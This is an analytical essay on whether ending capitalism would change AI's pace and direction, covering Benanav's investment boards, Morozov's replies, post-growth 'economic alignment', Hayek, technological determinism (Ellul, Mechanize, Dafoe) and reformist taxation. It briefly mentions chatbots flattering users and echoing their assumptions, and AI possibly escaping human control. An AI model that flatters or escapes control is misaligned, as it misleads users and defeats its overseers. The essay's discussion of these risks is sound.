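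The same rules allow a rough estimate of whether a society could afford to develop a frontier model. If an economy of $30 trillion a year, about the size of the American one, invested 20% of its resources and divided them equally among twenty boards, each board would have $300 billion a year. Anthropic's computing commitments for the next twelve months, $70 billion, would take 23% of one board's budget, about the same share as the school system in Benanav's example. The $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital goods in 2026 would use up the budgets of more than two boards. Such a society could therefore afford a frontier laboratory if a board wanted one, but it could match today's industry only by taking a lot from other sectors.

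Growth would be harder to sustain. If training costs kept multiplying by 3.5 each year, a laboratory that began with 1% of a board's budget would need 3.5% in the second year, 12% in the third, 43% in the fourth and 150% in the fifth. Private investors also face limits, but they may accept huge costs in the hope of a huge return, while Benanav's boards earn no return. The laboratory would have to persuade its board each time that the next model was worth more than the sector's other uses for the money. It would also need power stations and chip factories, which fall under other boards, so several elected bodies could refuse.

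Firms may be able to get round the boards, because they can spend their operating budgets as they like, including on rented equipment. A company with a popular chatbot could rent existing chips and train a new model on them without asking anyone, unless the rules treat a training run as an investment. The boards would still decide how many data centres to build, so they would have more control over the rate of AI development than over what companies did with existing chips. Frontier AI would probably advance more slowly than now, though this is an inference from a design that no country has tried.

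### Can a society judge AI before using it?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, doubts that boards could choose well even if they worked as Benanav intends. In his Ideas Letter essay *Socialism After AI*, he accuses socialists of clinging to the neutrality thesis, the view that only a technology's owners need to change. They once said this about railways and nuclear plants, and now they say it about language models. Morozov thinks Benanav's plan repeats the mistake in a more sophisticated form, because boards choose the aims and technology is only the means of achieving them.

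Morozov's evidence is that commercial decisions shaped today's chatbots. Companies trained them on cheaply scraped text, tuned them to sound fluent and plausible, and charged by usage. They also chose a conversational interface, which encourages users to become attached to the system. New owners who kept all this would inherit much of what they disliked, but they could change it. Morozov thinks language models could have developed differently and still might, for instance if communities selected the training data. His version of the argument is milder than that of Castoriadis, who thought society's whole outlook had to change first.

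Morozov's deeper objection is that a board needs values by which to judge an AI system, but people form some of those values by using AI. Students and teachers are already revising their ideas of what counts as cheating, and writers are revising their ideas of authorship. "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life," he writes, and no assembly could have worked out beforehand what it would mean. He imagines a board that orders AI to be fair, private, energy-efficient and good for well-being. The result, which he calls "woke AI by democratic mandate", might satisfy every rule and still feel to its users like something other people had designed without consulting them.

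He would rather have many experiments going at once. A city might maintain open models trained on public documents and use them in clinics, schools and housing offices under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would live with these systems for a while and then keep, change or abandon them.

### Scarce resources

Benanav agrees that people discover what a technology is for by using it. In his reply in The Ideas Letter, he says this was also true of railways and electricity, and that having a child or moving abroad changes what a person values too, yet people still make such choices. His boards would vote on rival projects, see what happened and change course, so they would not need to agree on a list of values first.

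Benanav's main reply is that large projects compete for resources. A small experiment needs few, but an AI system for all of a city's schools and clinics takes specialised staff, computing power and energy that the city could use to cut its carbon emissions. He complains that Morozov never says who would choose between the AI system and the emissions cuts.

Benanav would put green energy ahead of generative AI, and he supports that preference with two claims about AI that have not held up well. One is that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, are often announced but "remain undelivered". Companies now sell such agents, though they are far from dependable on long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or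 more. This means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR adds that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

Benanav also claims that AI, unlike solar power and batteries, lacks rapid and sustained falls in cost. The total cost of frontier AI is rising, but a given amount of computing has become much cheaper, as Epoch AI's figures on chips show. Both corrections weaken the case for ranking AI below green energy. They do not affect the argument from scarcity, which becomes more pressing if AI is useful, because more projects will then need the same electricity.

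In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that he never set local experiments against collective control, and that he had asked for experiments "at scale, with real resources". He also says that Benanav misunderstood his complaint about committees. He was worried that they would cause alienation, not that they would slow innovation, because a value that a distant board hands down means less to people than one they have fought for.

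Morozov then challenges the word "scarce". People's views of what counts as a resource, and of which uses compete for it, have changed over history, and he regards efficiency as an idea belonging to the competitive firm. Benanav's firms would have budgets and could go into receivership, so they would have to justify even care for the sick in their accounts. Morozov thinks the most radical act is sometimes to create a situation in which the old dilemma no longer arises.

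Benanav has a stronger argument than Morozov on how to divide resources. Morozov admits that Benanav wanted blueprints and got "a mood board". New technology does occasionally remove the need to choose between two uses of a resource. Until it does, whatever the history of the word "scarcity", the electricity that runs a data centre cannot also heat homes.

Morozov is more persuasive about political appeal. He suspects most people would choose colonising Mars over endless meetings about a shrinking economy. He notes that people who build software with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes programs from plain instructions, feel they are creating something now, without waiting for a better society. He also complained that Benanav had not explained how his system would come about. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) has since proposed a sequence of major reforms, each of which would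 shift the balance of power and make the next one possible. So even the fullest plan for choosing technology after capitalism does not depend on a revolution.

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, criticises both men in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite*. He argues that they treat AI as a tool that politics can redirect, when it is capitalism's own way of reasoning built into machines. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig devised a method for finding the best value of one quantity under many constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets nutritional needs. Economists built their theories of rational choice from similar mathematics, sometimes working with the same people. Machine learning also optimises, using large amounts of data.

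Weatherby adds that AI companies already do what the two socialists propose. They make forecasts from vast records of behaviour, and they experiment. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a vending machine business. It ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation as marketing and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then made a second AI model chief executive. Results improved, though the company thought this might have happened in spite of the second model. Weatherby concludes that the logic of AI points towards replacing executives, but insists that he is not recommending it.

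However, a shared origin does not tie mathematics to one economic system, and Weatherby himself gives a counterexample. Dantzig borrowed from Wassily Leontief's attempts to map a whole national economy, and his method suggested to some people that planning could work. Weatherby also agrees with Benanav that a choice among several aims has to be political, and quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off".

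### An economy that aims at enough

Post-growth economists start by asking what the economy is for. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act as people intend. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can hardly align AI with human well-being while they work in an economy organized around endless growth rather than well-being. Their remedies would affect the rate, direction and control of AI in different ways.

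The principle behind these proposals is satisficing, which means meeting several basic needs at once, within limits, without pushing any single aim to the extreme. They use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as a guide, a diagram whose inner ring marks the least that people need and whose outer ring marks what the planet can bear. Caps on data centres' energy use, or on computing itself, would affect the pace of AI development. O'Neill and colleagues prefer caps to efficiency alone because people tend to produce and consume more when efficiency improves.

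They want the world to govern AI as a commons, a shared resource that many overlapping bodies manage together. Laboratories might become non-profit organisations under collective ownership, or governments might create a joint research institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Developers would concentrate on specialised tools that people use to solve particular problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would hold back agents, which are systems that act on their own. When agents are already on sale, developers would have to withdraw them as well as decline to build more.

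Most of this is argument. The findings that O'Neill and colleagues do report concern the speed and reach of AI. They fit curves to past data and find that the length of task AI models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They infer that AI becomes over three times more capable each year, but a model that can finish tasks three times as long is not obviously three times as capable. They acknowledge that the trend may not hold for real-world work.

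They also compare job satisfaction with exposure to automation in 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, that relationship weakens or even reverses, because language models can do some of the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives. This is a good reason for a society to care which tasks it automates, but exposure is an estimate of what AI could do, and many exposed jobs may survive. Another chart places AI's effects on the Doughnut, but the scenario it shows is hypothetical. None of these results tests the central claim that AI would be safer if a post-growth economy produced it.

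The argument for that claim is weak where O'Neill and colleagues write that building AGI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Developers train models to predict text and succeed at tasks, not to raise national output. A non-profit laboratory using the same methods would face the same technical problem of getting a system to do what people intend. It is more plausible that the pursuit of growth makes companies hurry and neglect safety, as Lovely argues. Energy caps would relieve that pressure, but a capitalist government could impose them too.

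### Hayek's knowledge problem

Proposals to replace profit-led investment also face an objection that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised in the 1920s. He argued that without private ownership of machines and buildings there would be no market prices for them, so planners could not tell a thrifty method from a wasteful one. The Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath, Benanav's main inspiration, wanted planners to compare whole plans by their concrete results. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board set prices and adjust them whenever goods ran short or piled up.

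Friedrich Hayek shifted the focus of this "socialist calculation debate" from arithmetic to knowledge. He argued that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it.

Benanav's economy would handle everyday choices fairly well. Firms would still choose their suppliers, and competition for scarce chips would still raise their price in points, so users would economise. Investment would be harder, because a firm that failed to convince its sector's board would have few other places to seek a large sum, whereas an entrepreneur refused by ten investors under capitalism can try an eleventh. Board members would also risk at most an election defeat for backing a bad idea, while investors lose their own money. Benanav can reply that firms would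 test ideas from their operating budgets first, and that investors seeking profit also reject good ideas, such as changes that make work less exhausting. His system might well produce better software for schools but fewer expensive long shots, as AI was for much of its history.

Some people hope that AI will settle the debate in favour of planning. Soviet and Chilean officials tried versions of this idea with the computers of their time. Better computers help with Mises's problem because they can compare enormous numbers of possible plans. They help less with Hayek's, because an AI system can learn only from what has been recorded. However, phones and payment systems now record far more than anyone could in Hayek's day.

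James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg raised a different objection in 1991, which Morozov quotes against Benanav. They argued that even an all-knowing and benevolent planner could not plan for goods that nobody has imagined yet. AI systems that invent things would weaken this objection, but people would still have to decide which inventions they wanted. Benanav leaves that choice to the boards and uses machine learning only for forecasts. A society that hoped for more from AI planning would have to decide whether to build a very capable AI before it had one to consult.

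### If the majority wants fast AI

Boards that worked exactly as Benanav intends would fund the AI that voters wanted, which might be a lot. Schneier and Sanders report that Americans think AI is moving too fast, which suggests voters would want less. But Americans hold that view in an economy where losing a job usually means losing an income. Benanav would guarantee everyone housing, health care and a basic income, which should make automation less frightening.

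It could also make automation more attractive. Benanav expects care, health and education to take up much of society's labour because productivity in such work grows slowly. He also names a shorter working week as a project that voters might choose. A majority that wanted one would have a good reason to spend heavily on AI.

Benanav accepts that a society under his system might choose to push ahead with generative AI. In The Ideas Letter, he writes that Morozov may want this after capitalism, while he would put green energy first, and that democratic institutions should decide. His plan would change who controls AI and leave the rate and direction of its development to voters. O'Neill and colleagues are less neutral about the outcome. They want deeper democracy and firm limits on resources, and they trust communities to agree through discussion on what is "enough". If a community decided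 to use more than the limits allowed, it would have to either abandon the limits or override the democratic decision.

Another drawback of majority rule, for people who fear that AI could kill everyone, is that voters in one country can accept that risk for the whole world. A veto would help only if enough opponents of AI sat on the right board. Defence would have its own board, whose members would hear a strong case for developing AI quickly as long as rival states were building it.

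## The view that technology takes the same course under any economic system

Benanav's boards could refuse to pay for a bigger data centre, but technological determinists doubt that the refusal would last, whoever sat on them. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, thought people in every modern society end up adopting the most efficient method they know. The founders of Mechanize, an American company that wants to automate all work, think inventions follow from one another in much the same order everywhere. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks competition eventually forces societies to adopt whatever makes their rivals stronger. Only Dafoe's explanation makes clear what a revolution would have to change, which is the competition between societies.

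### Ellul on technique and revolution

Ellul's main book on the subject, *The Technological Society*, came out in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any rationally devised method that is the most efficient available for its purpose. This includes machines, but also accounting systems, police filing systems and advertising campaigns.

Ellul argued that once people can measure which method works best, they no longer have a real choice, any more than they can choose whether four is greater than three. In his view, surgeons who learn to perform an operation that was once impossible will perform it. He also argued that new techniques create problems that only further techniques can solve. Cars, for instance, need traffic lights, insurance and driving tests. Ellul concluded that technique grows almost by itself, and that politicians mostly approve what technicians have already made necessary.

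Ellul thought it useless to rail against capitalism, because the machine, not capitalism, had created the modern world. He even saw capitalism as an obstacle to technique, since an owner may shelve an invention that would make his existing plant worthless. He thought economic planning suited technique better. If he was right, ending capitalism might remove an obstacle to AI development.

In *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969), Jacques Ellul argued that modern revolutions had left the state stronger than they found it. Revolutionaries took over the administration, the army and the factories to use them, and then needed them to run well. In 1914, for example, Lenin attacked Frederick Taylor's system of timing and standardising workers' movements as enslavement by the machine. In 1918, when he had an economy to run, he urged Soviet industry to study the system and adopt what was useful. Ellul thought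 a revolution against technique was possible in principle, but its supporters would have to accept lower efficiency and a lower standard of living, and few revolutionaries were proposing that.

Jacques Ellul's pessimism wavered. In *Changer de révolution* (1982), he suggested that small computers and automation might make possible a decentralised socialism with much shorter working hours. By 1988, in *The Technological Bluff*, he thought the chance had gone.

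Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who admired Ellul's *The Technological Society*, concluded that people could regain their freedom only through a revolution against industrial technology. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. Ellul himself rejected violence on Christian grounds. Kaczynski's conclusion is also inconsistent with his own premises, because if people adopt technology for its efficiency, the survivors of a collapse would have good reason to rebuild it.

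Ellul's critics object that a method is efficient only relative to a goal, which people have to choose. The same AI assistant can be an efficient way to give patients more of a doctor's time or to reduce the number of doctors. Ellul might answer that modern societies all measure much the same things, but that is a claim about their aims, which socialists hope to change.

Governments have also persisted with inferior methods. From the 1930s Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists could not teach the subject freely until the mid-1960s. Ellul could reply that genetics won in the end, but a government can keep a bad method until somebody penalises it for the mistake, and Ellul did not explain who does that. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe summarises Ellul's view as the claim that people choose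 under pressure from the requirements of technique. Later historians looked for this pressure where engineers and managers made their decisions, and found people with interests and ideas but nothing that matched Ellul's description.

### Inventions that several people make at once

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, are as deterministic as Ellul but much more optimistic. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, distinguishes optimistic technological determinism, which expects new technology to improve society, from the critical variety. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company, so they have a commercial interest in persuading readers that full automation is inevitable.

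They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will reach the bottom. Their main evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same invention at almost the same time:

- In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium.
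- Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.
- On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with nearly identical telephones. Bell's application was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that scientific discoveries are normally made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once need explaining. Barnett and colleagues infer that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. Applying this to AI, they use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that around 2020 the world first had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

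Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If one AI laboratory closed, another would probably reach similar results before long, which makes it harder to slow AI by changing the economy of one country. It is weaker evidence that the economic system makes no difference, because somebody has to pay for the prerequisites. Hall and Héroult needed a lot of electricity to make aluminum, and they could get it because manufacturers had spent the previous decade improving generators for customers who wanted electric light. Nvidia's revenue likewise comes from customers who chose to buy its chips. An economy that spent less on chips would have had the prerequisites for GPT-4 later, and someone would still have had to find more than $100 million for the training run.

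The examples also come from similar societies. All six inventors worked in market economies with patent laws, and the two jet engines came from countries that were rearming against each other. These cases show that capitalism can produce the same invention twice, but to show that another system would produce it too, Barnett and colleagues need examples from societies that developed separately.

Lists of simultaneous inventions are also limited because they include only things that somebody invented. A device that several societies could have built but none tried to build leaves no record.

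### Aztecs and Spaniards

Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs and the Spanish as an example of societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the two peoples had had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials, a monarch and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they compare this to octopuses and humans evolving similar eyes.

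The comparison leaves out a lot. The Aztecs worked gold, silver and copper but had no iron tools, and their best blades were made of volcanic glass. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago adds that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but used no carts on them. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals strong enough to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. The historians' explanation is reasonable for heavy wagons, but it does not account for the absence of handcarts on good roads.

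Drago gives other examples. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, because people there had other ways of organising themselves.

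A determinist can reply that the wheel, the state and durable concrete all spread in the end. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since any technology a society lacks may not have arrived yet. The wheel's arrival in Mexico also does not support the claim that societies converge by solving the same problems, because it came through conquest. The Spanish, who conquered the Aztec capital in 1521, brought carts and iron tools with them.

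### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that governments have held back some technologies. They treat nuclear power as an exception because other fuels can replace it, and human cloning as another because any advantage from it would take generations to appear. They claim that bans fail when a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can match. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

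Drago notices that the essay's claim has narrowed. At first it was that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, but now it covers only technologies that give a decisive advantage. He thinks the narrower claim is also impossible to test, because any technology that people successfully hold back can count as not decisive. This objection is a little unfair, since one can often judge beforehand whether a technology will win wars or cut costs. Most people in 1945, for example, could see that nuclear weapons would matter a great deal, more than cloning does today.

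The narrower claim also allows for delay, which can be very valuable. The German ban on the ribbon loom lasted long enough for weavers to live out their working lives. If AI may escape human control, a ten-year delay would give researchers more time to work out how to prevent that. Barnett and colleagues think delay would be a mistake, because automation could bring cures that save or lengthen billions of lives. Their objection is serious, but it matters only if people can slow AI down.

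The essay also leaves open who will own the machines. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people will live on investments, charity and government payments, which the rich have never managed to abolish. Drago doubts this, comparing a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can neglect the population because they don't depend on its work for income. If Barnett's forecast is right, ownership of the machines will matter more than ever, even if nobody can choose which machines to build.

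### Why full automation might win

Barnett and colleagues then argue that AI will replace workers, not merely assist them. They compare a vacuum cleaner, which speeds up cleaning but still needs a person, with a robot that cleans by itself. A thousand such robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same holds for almost every job. They predict that companies that recognise this will do well while the rest struggle, and that any nation that declines advanced AI will soon fall far behind.

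This argument extends to nations what Marx said about the employer who keeps the old method. Barnett and colleagues call the economic incentives behind it "unavoidable" and place them alongside the laws of physics. But a robot outcompetes a person using a vacuum cleaner only if somebody compares their costs and can act on the result. Under Benanav's rules, a firm that cleaned more cheaply could not use its profits to expand and drive out the others. Socialists and Mechanize agree about what competition does to firms but disagree about whether anyone can change the rules. Simultaneous invention is not evidence for either side of that disagreement.

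Drago argues instead that AI that assists people could remain competitive, because far more people want tools that keep them employed than there are companies that want to replace their staff. With more customers, developers would get more feedback and improve their products faster. He runs a business of this kind, Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users, so both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest. His argument also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, which is now less of an obstacle to automation. He admits that his market will shrink if enough people lose their incomes first.

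### Steering technology, and paths not taken

Drago argues more broadly that people have deliberately changed the order in which technologies arrive. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, manufacturers learned to make the equipment cheaply, and they now compete on price. (Drago says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide share is nearer a third.) The American space programme went to the Moon decades before any company would have found a reason to, and it was an early, steady customer for makers of integrated circuits.

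Drago's best example is AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept the design secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return. He says most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that such choices have brought general AI decades closer.

OpenAI's founders probably brought the AI breakthrough forward, though any claim that they did so by decades is a guess. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argues that such a breakthrough can come only within a limited period. Researchers knew the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. After that, any doctoral student could have tried them, so someone would soon have found out how well they worked. On this view, the founders could choose when the breakthrough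 came within that period, but could not have moved the period very far.

Drago's cases all come from countries with capitalist economies. They suggest that governments and donors can steer technology, but not that anyone has to abolish capitalism first. The United States also pursued the Moon landing to compete with a rival superpower, so the landing is as much an example of what competition between states can do as of free choice.

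Historians and sociologists of technology have built a more detailed case against determinism since the 1980s. Social constructivists study how particular machines developed, and usually find competing designs and disagreement about what the machine was for. Their usual example is the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how athletic young men in the 1870s and 1880s liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders wanted a safer one. Air-filled tyres began as a way to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists thought them unmanly until bicycles that had them began to win races. At the time nobody could have known that the low "safety" bicycle would become standard.

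The safety bicycle became the standard design almost everywhere, including in the Soviet Union and Mao's China. This later history supports the determinists, although the bicycle's early history supports the constructivists. Dafoe thinks claims about lost alternatives are often exaggerated. Some people believe, for example, that the electric cars of the early twentieth century could have beaten petrol cars if investors had backed them. Dafoe suspects that in most such cases the winner would have won anyway, because its advantages and drawbacks mattered more than people's early choices.

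Constructivists also have a political objection. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, since citizens have nothing to vote on if a technology is coming whatever they do. Drago's related complaint about Mechanize is that people who believe an outcome is inevitable need not feel responsible for bringing it about. Dean suspects that talk of inevitability helps AI companies raise money. These objections are reasons to distrust the people who make the claim. Dafoe answers that activists also lose if they underestimate the obstacles they face, because they will spend their effort where other people's reactions cancel it out.

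### Dafoe and the pressure of competition

Dafoe accepts that people make every decision about technology. He asks why, over centuries, their separate decisions add up to a trend that nobody chose. His theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, is meant to connect the trend described by Ellul with the decisions that constructivists wrote about.

Dafoe argues that competition pushes people to adopt new technologies, whereas historians used to say that technology only gives them the option. Any society may at first use or ignore a new technology. But if one society uses it and becomes richer or better armed, its neighbours must adopt it too or gradually lose trade, territory or independence to those that have it. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if most people never wanted it.

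A government can imagine a future defeat and rearm to avoid it, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. This explains why historians who study a single decision rarely see the pressure from military rivals. Wars are rare, and the officials making the decision talk about greatness or progress, but they may hold those ideas because their predecessors faced enemies.

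The theory works better over long periods because small differences in growth take decades to add up. Suppose a country declines a technology and grows by 2% a year, while its rival adopts it and grows by 3%. The rival's economy will take about 71 years to double in size relative to the other, so the first country can do without the technology for a couple of generations. If the technology lets the rival grow by 10% a year, the same doubling takes about nine years. Nobody knows whether AI will have an effect that large. If it does not, countries will have far more freedom than Mechanize supposes.

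Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. For about two centuries they kept gunsmiths under central control and restricted the production of firearms, which helped preserve a social order with the samurai at the top. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his guns and demanded trade. He said he would return the next year with more ships. In 1868 reformers overthrew the shogunate, and the new government set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

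Dafoe exaggerates how completely Japan gave up the gun. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, and farmers used them to protect their crops, but the country missed two centuries of improvements in firearms elsewhere. The case still shows that a society with few enemies can refuse a powerful technology for a long time, and that the refusal can end abruptly. Japan had the protection of being an island, and a kingdom on the Asian steppe could not have held out for that long.

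His other example fits the theory less well. Britain once had many small local power companies, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited the country's taste for local democracy. Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926, and most of it was running by the mid-1930s, but Dafoe says the local companies lasted until the Second World War made the cost unbearable. The expense was enough to make the British give up an arrangement they liked, even in peacetime, which fits the economic half of the theory better than the military half.

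Competition also does not determine how a government responds. China faced the same Western navies as Japan and did not modernise as thoroughly, even though it had a longer history as a unified state. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory, because China then lost a series of wars, the last of them to Japan. The history of gunpowder in Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* is harder for the theory to explain. Gunpowder came from China, and armies all over Eurasia used it with skill, yet by the 1700s Europeans were far ahead, even though many of the others had fought wars too. Hoffman treats war as a tournament in which rulers spend money to win a prize, and armies that use guns a lot learn how to make better ones. How much a ruler spends depends on what he can gain, what his subjects will let him take from them, and what kind of enemy he faces.

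Hoffman's argument implies that politics can matter even when rivalry is intense. Two countries under the same threat may develop a weapon at very different speeds because their rulers answer to different people. A socialist government that had to win votes for every data centre might therefore build AI more slowly than a capitalist rival, at least until it felt threatened.

Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, and that a more global culture has weakened this kind of selection. Britain, for example, does not base its housing policy on fear of invasion. But he adds that politicians still respond strongly to claims that their country is losing ground to an adversary. AI is one of the subjects about which they hear such claims most often.

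### Whether ending capitalism would end the competition

In Dafoe's theory, competition forces societies to adopt inventions. If that is right, a revolution could make a difference to the extent that it ended the competition, whereas it could make none if physics fixed the order in which inventions came.

If a country abolished capitalism, central planning would end most competition between its own AI laboratories, while market socialism would keep it. Neither would affect competition from abroad. A socialist country surrounded by capitalist ones would have to export in competition with companies that used AI freely, and it would have to consider how its neighbours' armies were using AI. If every major power abolished capitalism, companies would no longer compete for export markets for private profit, but governments could still fear one another.

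*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, runs into this problem. Despite its title, the essay blames both capitalism and rivalry between states. Like Lovely, the author thinks that competition penalizes companies for taking care over safety, and adds that a government that pauses expects other governments to continue in secret. The author writes that the market would force chief executives to keep building AGI even if they all thought it was dangerous. *Driven to Extinction*, a post that makes the same case, calls capitalism "only part of the picture". In a reply to a reader of the forum essay, the author went further and said that every form of competitive pressure would have to end for humanity to survive.

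That is a much larger demand than the abolition of capitalism, and the essay does not show that it is necessary. The essay assumes that states would race even if they all believed that AGI would kill everyone. Suppose a government cares ten times as much about avoiding extinction as it does about winning. If its rival is not racing, it should build AGI only if it thinks the risk of extinction is below one in eleven, because above that the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. If the rival is already racing, holding back no longer removes the danger, and the government might race at a much higher risk. The result depends on how dangerous governments think AGI is and whether they can check what others are doing. The structure of competition does not fix either of these, though the essay assumes it does.

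The essay also claims that someone with enough computing power could build AGI in a basement, but frontier AI currently needs data centres large enough for a government to find. Readers on the forum also complained that the author had written the essay with ChatGPT and quoted its praise at length as a sign that the reasoning was sound. One reader, who agreed with much of the essay, pointed out that a chatbot tends to reflect its user's assumptions, so its failure to object is not evidence that the argument is right.

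Researchers and officials under a single socialist world government would still compete for budgets and prestige, and some would exaggerate what their AI projects could do and play down the risks. But unlike rival companies or armies, they would have someone above them who could cancel all the competing projects, so no group would have to fear that another would carry on.

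## The view that AI can be steered without ending capitalism

Reformers accept much of the socialist account of what drives AI, but they think governments can change which kinds of AI are profitable without abolishing private ownership. For this to work, inventors have to respond to taxes, subsidies and laws, and governments have to be able to tax and regulate some of the richest companies in the world.

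### Schneier's two kinds of problem

Schneier and Sanders count AI's factual mistakes, missing context and gullibility as technological problems. Developers want to fix these and have made progress. Better engineering will not settle who gains from AI, who pays for its electricity or whether publishers earn anything from the work it learns from, because those depend on incentives. Flattery is partly a technological problem and partly a problem of incentives, since engineers could reduce it but flattering products sell.

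Proponents of this view also distinguish between what the technology requires and how companies choose to use computing power. The technology does not require companies to keep retraining their models at the largest possible scale, or to run one on every web search. American laboratories do so because they expect it to be profitable. Chinese developers, who have less access to advanced chips, have built smaller models that run on ordinary hardware and released them for free.

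Schneier and Sanders want to steer AI and say they do not want to slow it. They would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax and redistribute the companies' profits, enforce antitrust law, and require directors to consider people other than majority shareholders. They reject research pauses, data-centre moratoria and government screening of frontier models because they think the problem is social, not technological. They also think China's open models make holding back futile.

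A reader commented on the essay that some capabilities are dangerous whoever owns them. Taxing the profits from a model that can break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon does not make it safe, and giving the model away lets more people use it. This is a serious gap in the essay. Steering AI is also harder to separate from slowing it than the essay suggests, because a company that had to pay the full cost of its electricity would probably train fewer large models. Schneier and Sanders themselves wanted public limits on training in their essay on nationalisation, posted a day later.

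### How prices steer inventors

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. China's lean models are a plausible example, since American export controls made advanced chips scarce there. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, developed the idea into a theory of how profit directs invention. According to *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), an invention pays better if the goods made with it sell for a high price, and also if more people can use it.

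In lecture slides for his course on growth, Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, compares the value of an invention for skilled workers with the value of one for unskilled workers. The ratio of the two values equals the ratio of the prices of the goods each group makes, raised to a power, times the ratio of the groups' sizes:

V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

V is the value of an invention, p is the price of the goods, and H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much labour contributes to production. The smaller β is, the more strongly inventors respond to prices.

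Suppose β is 0.5, so the price ratio is squared. There are twice as many skilled workers as unskilled ones, but the goods they make sell for 80% as much. An invention for skilled workers is then worth 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 times as much as one for unskilled workers, so inventors will prefer to make it. If the government taxes the goods that skilled workers make, so that producers keep only 80% of the price, the price ratio falls to 0.64 and the value ratio to 0.64² × 2 = 0.82. Inventors now do better by working on tools for unskilled workers, without being ordered to. In the full model, prices also adjust as new inventions arrive, so inventors stop switching once both kinds pay equally well.

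Each of the reformers' tools changes part of this formula. Taxes change prices, public purchasing enlarges a market, and research grants make one kind of invention cheaper than another. Labour law changes what employers pay for labour, and so how much they can save by replacing it. The formula compares two kinds of invention, so it concerns the direction of technology and not its overall pace.

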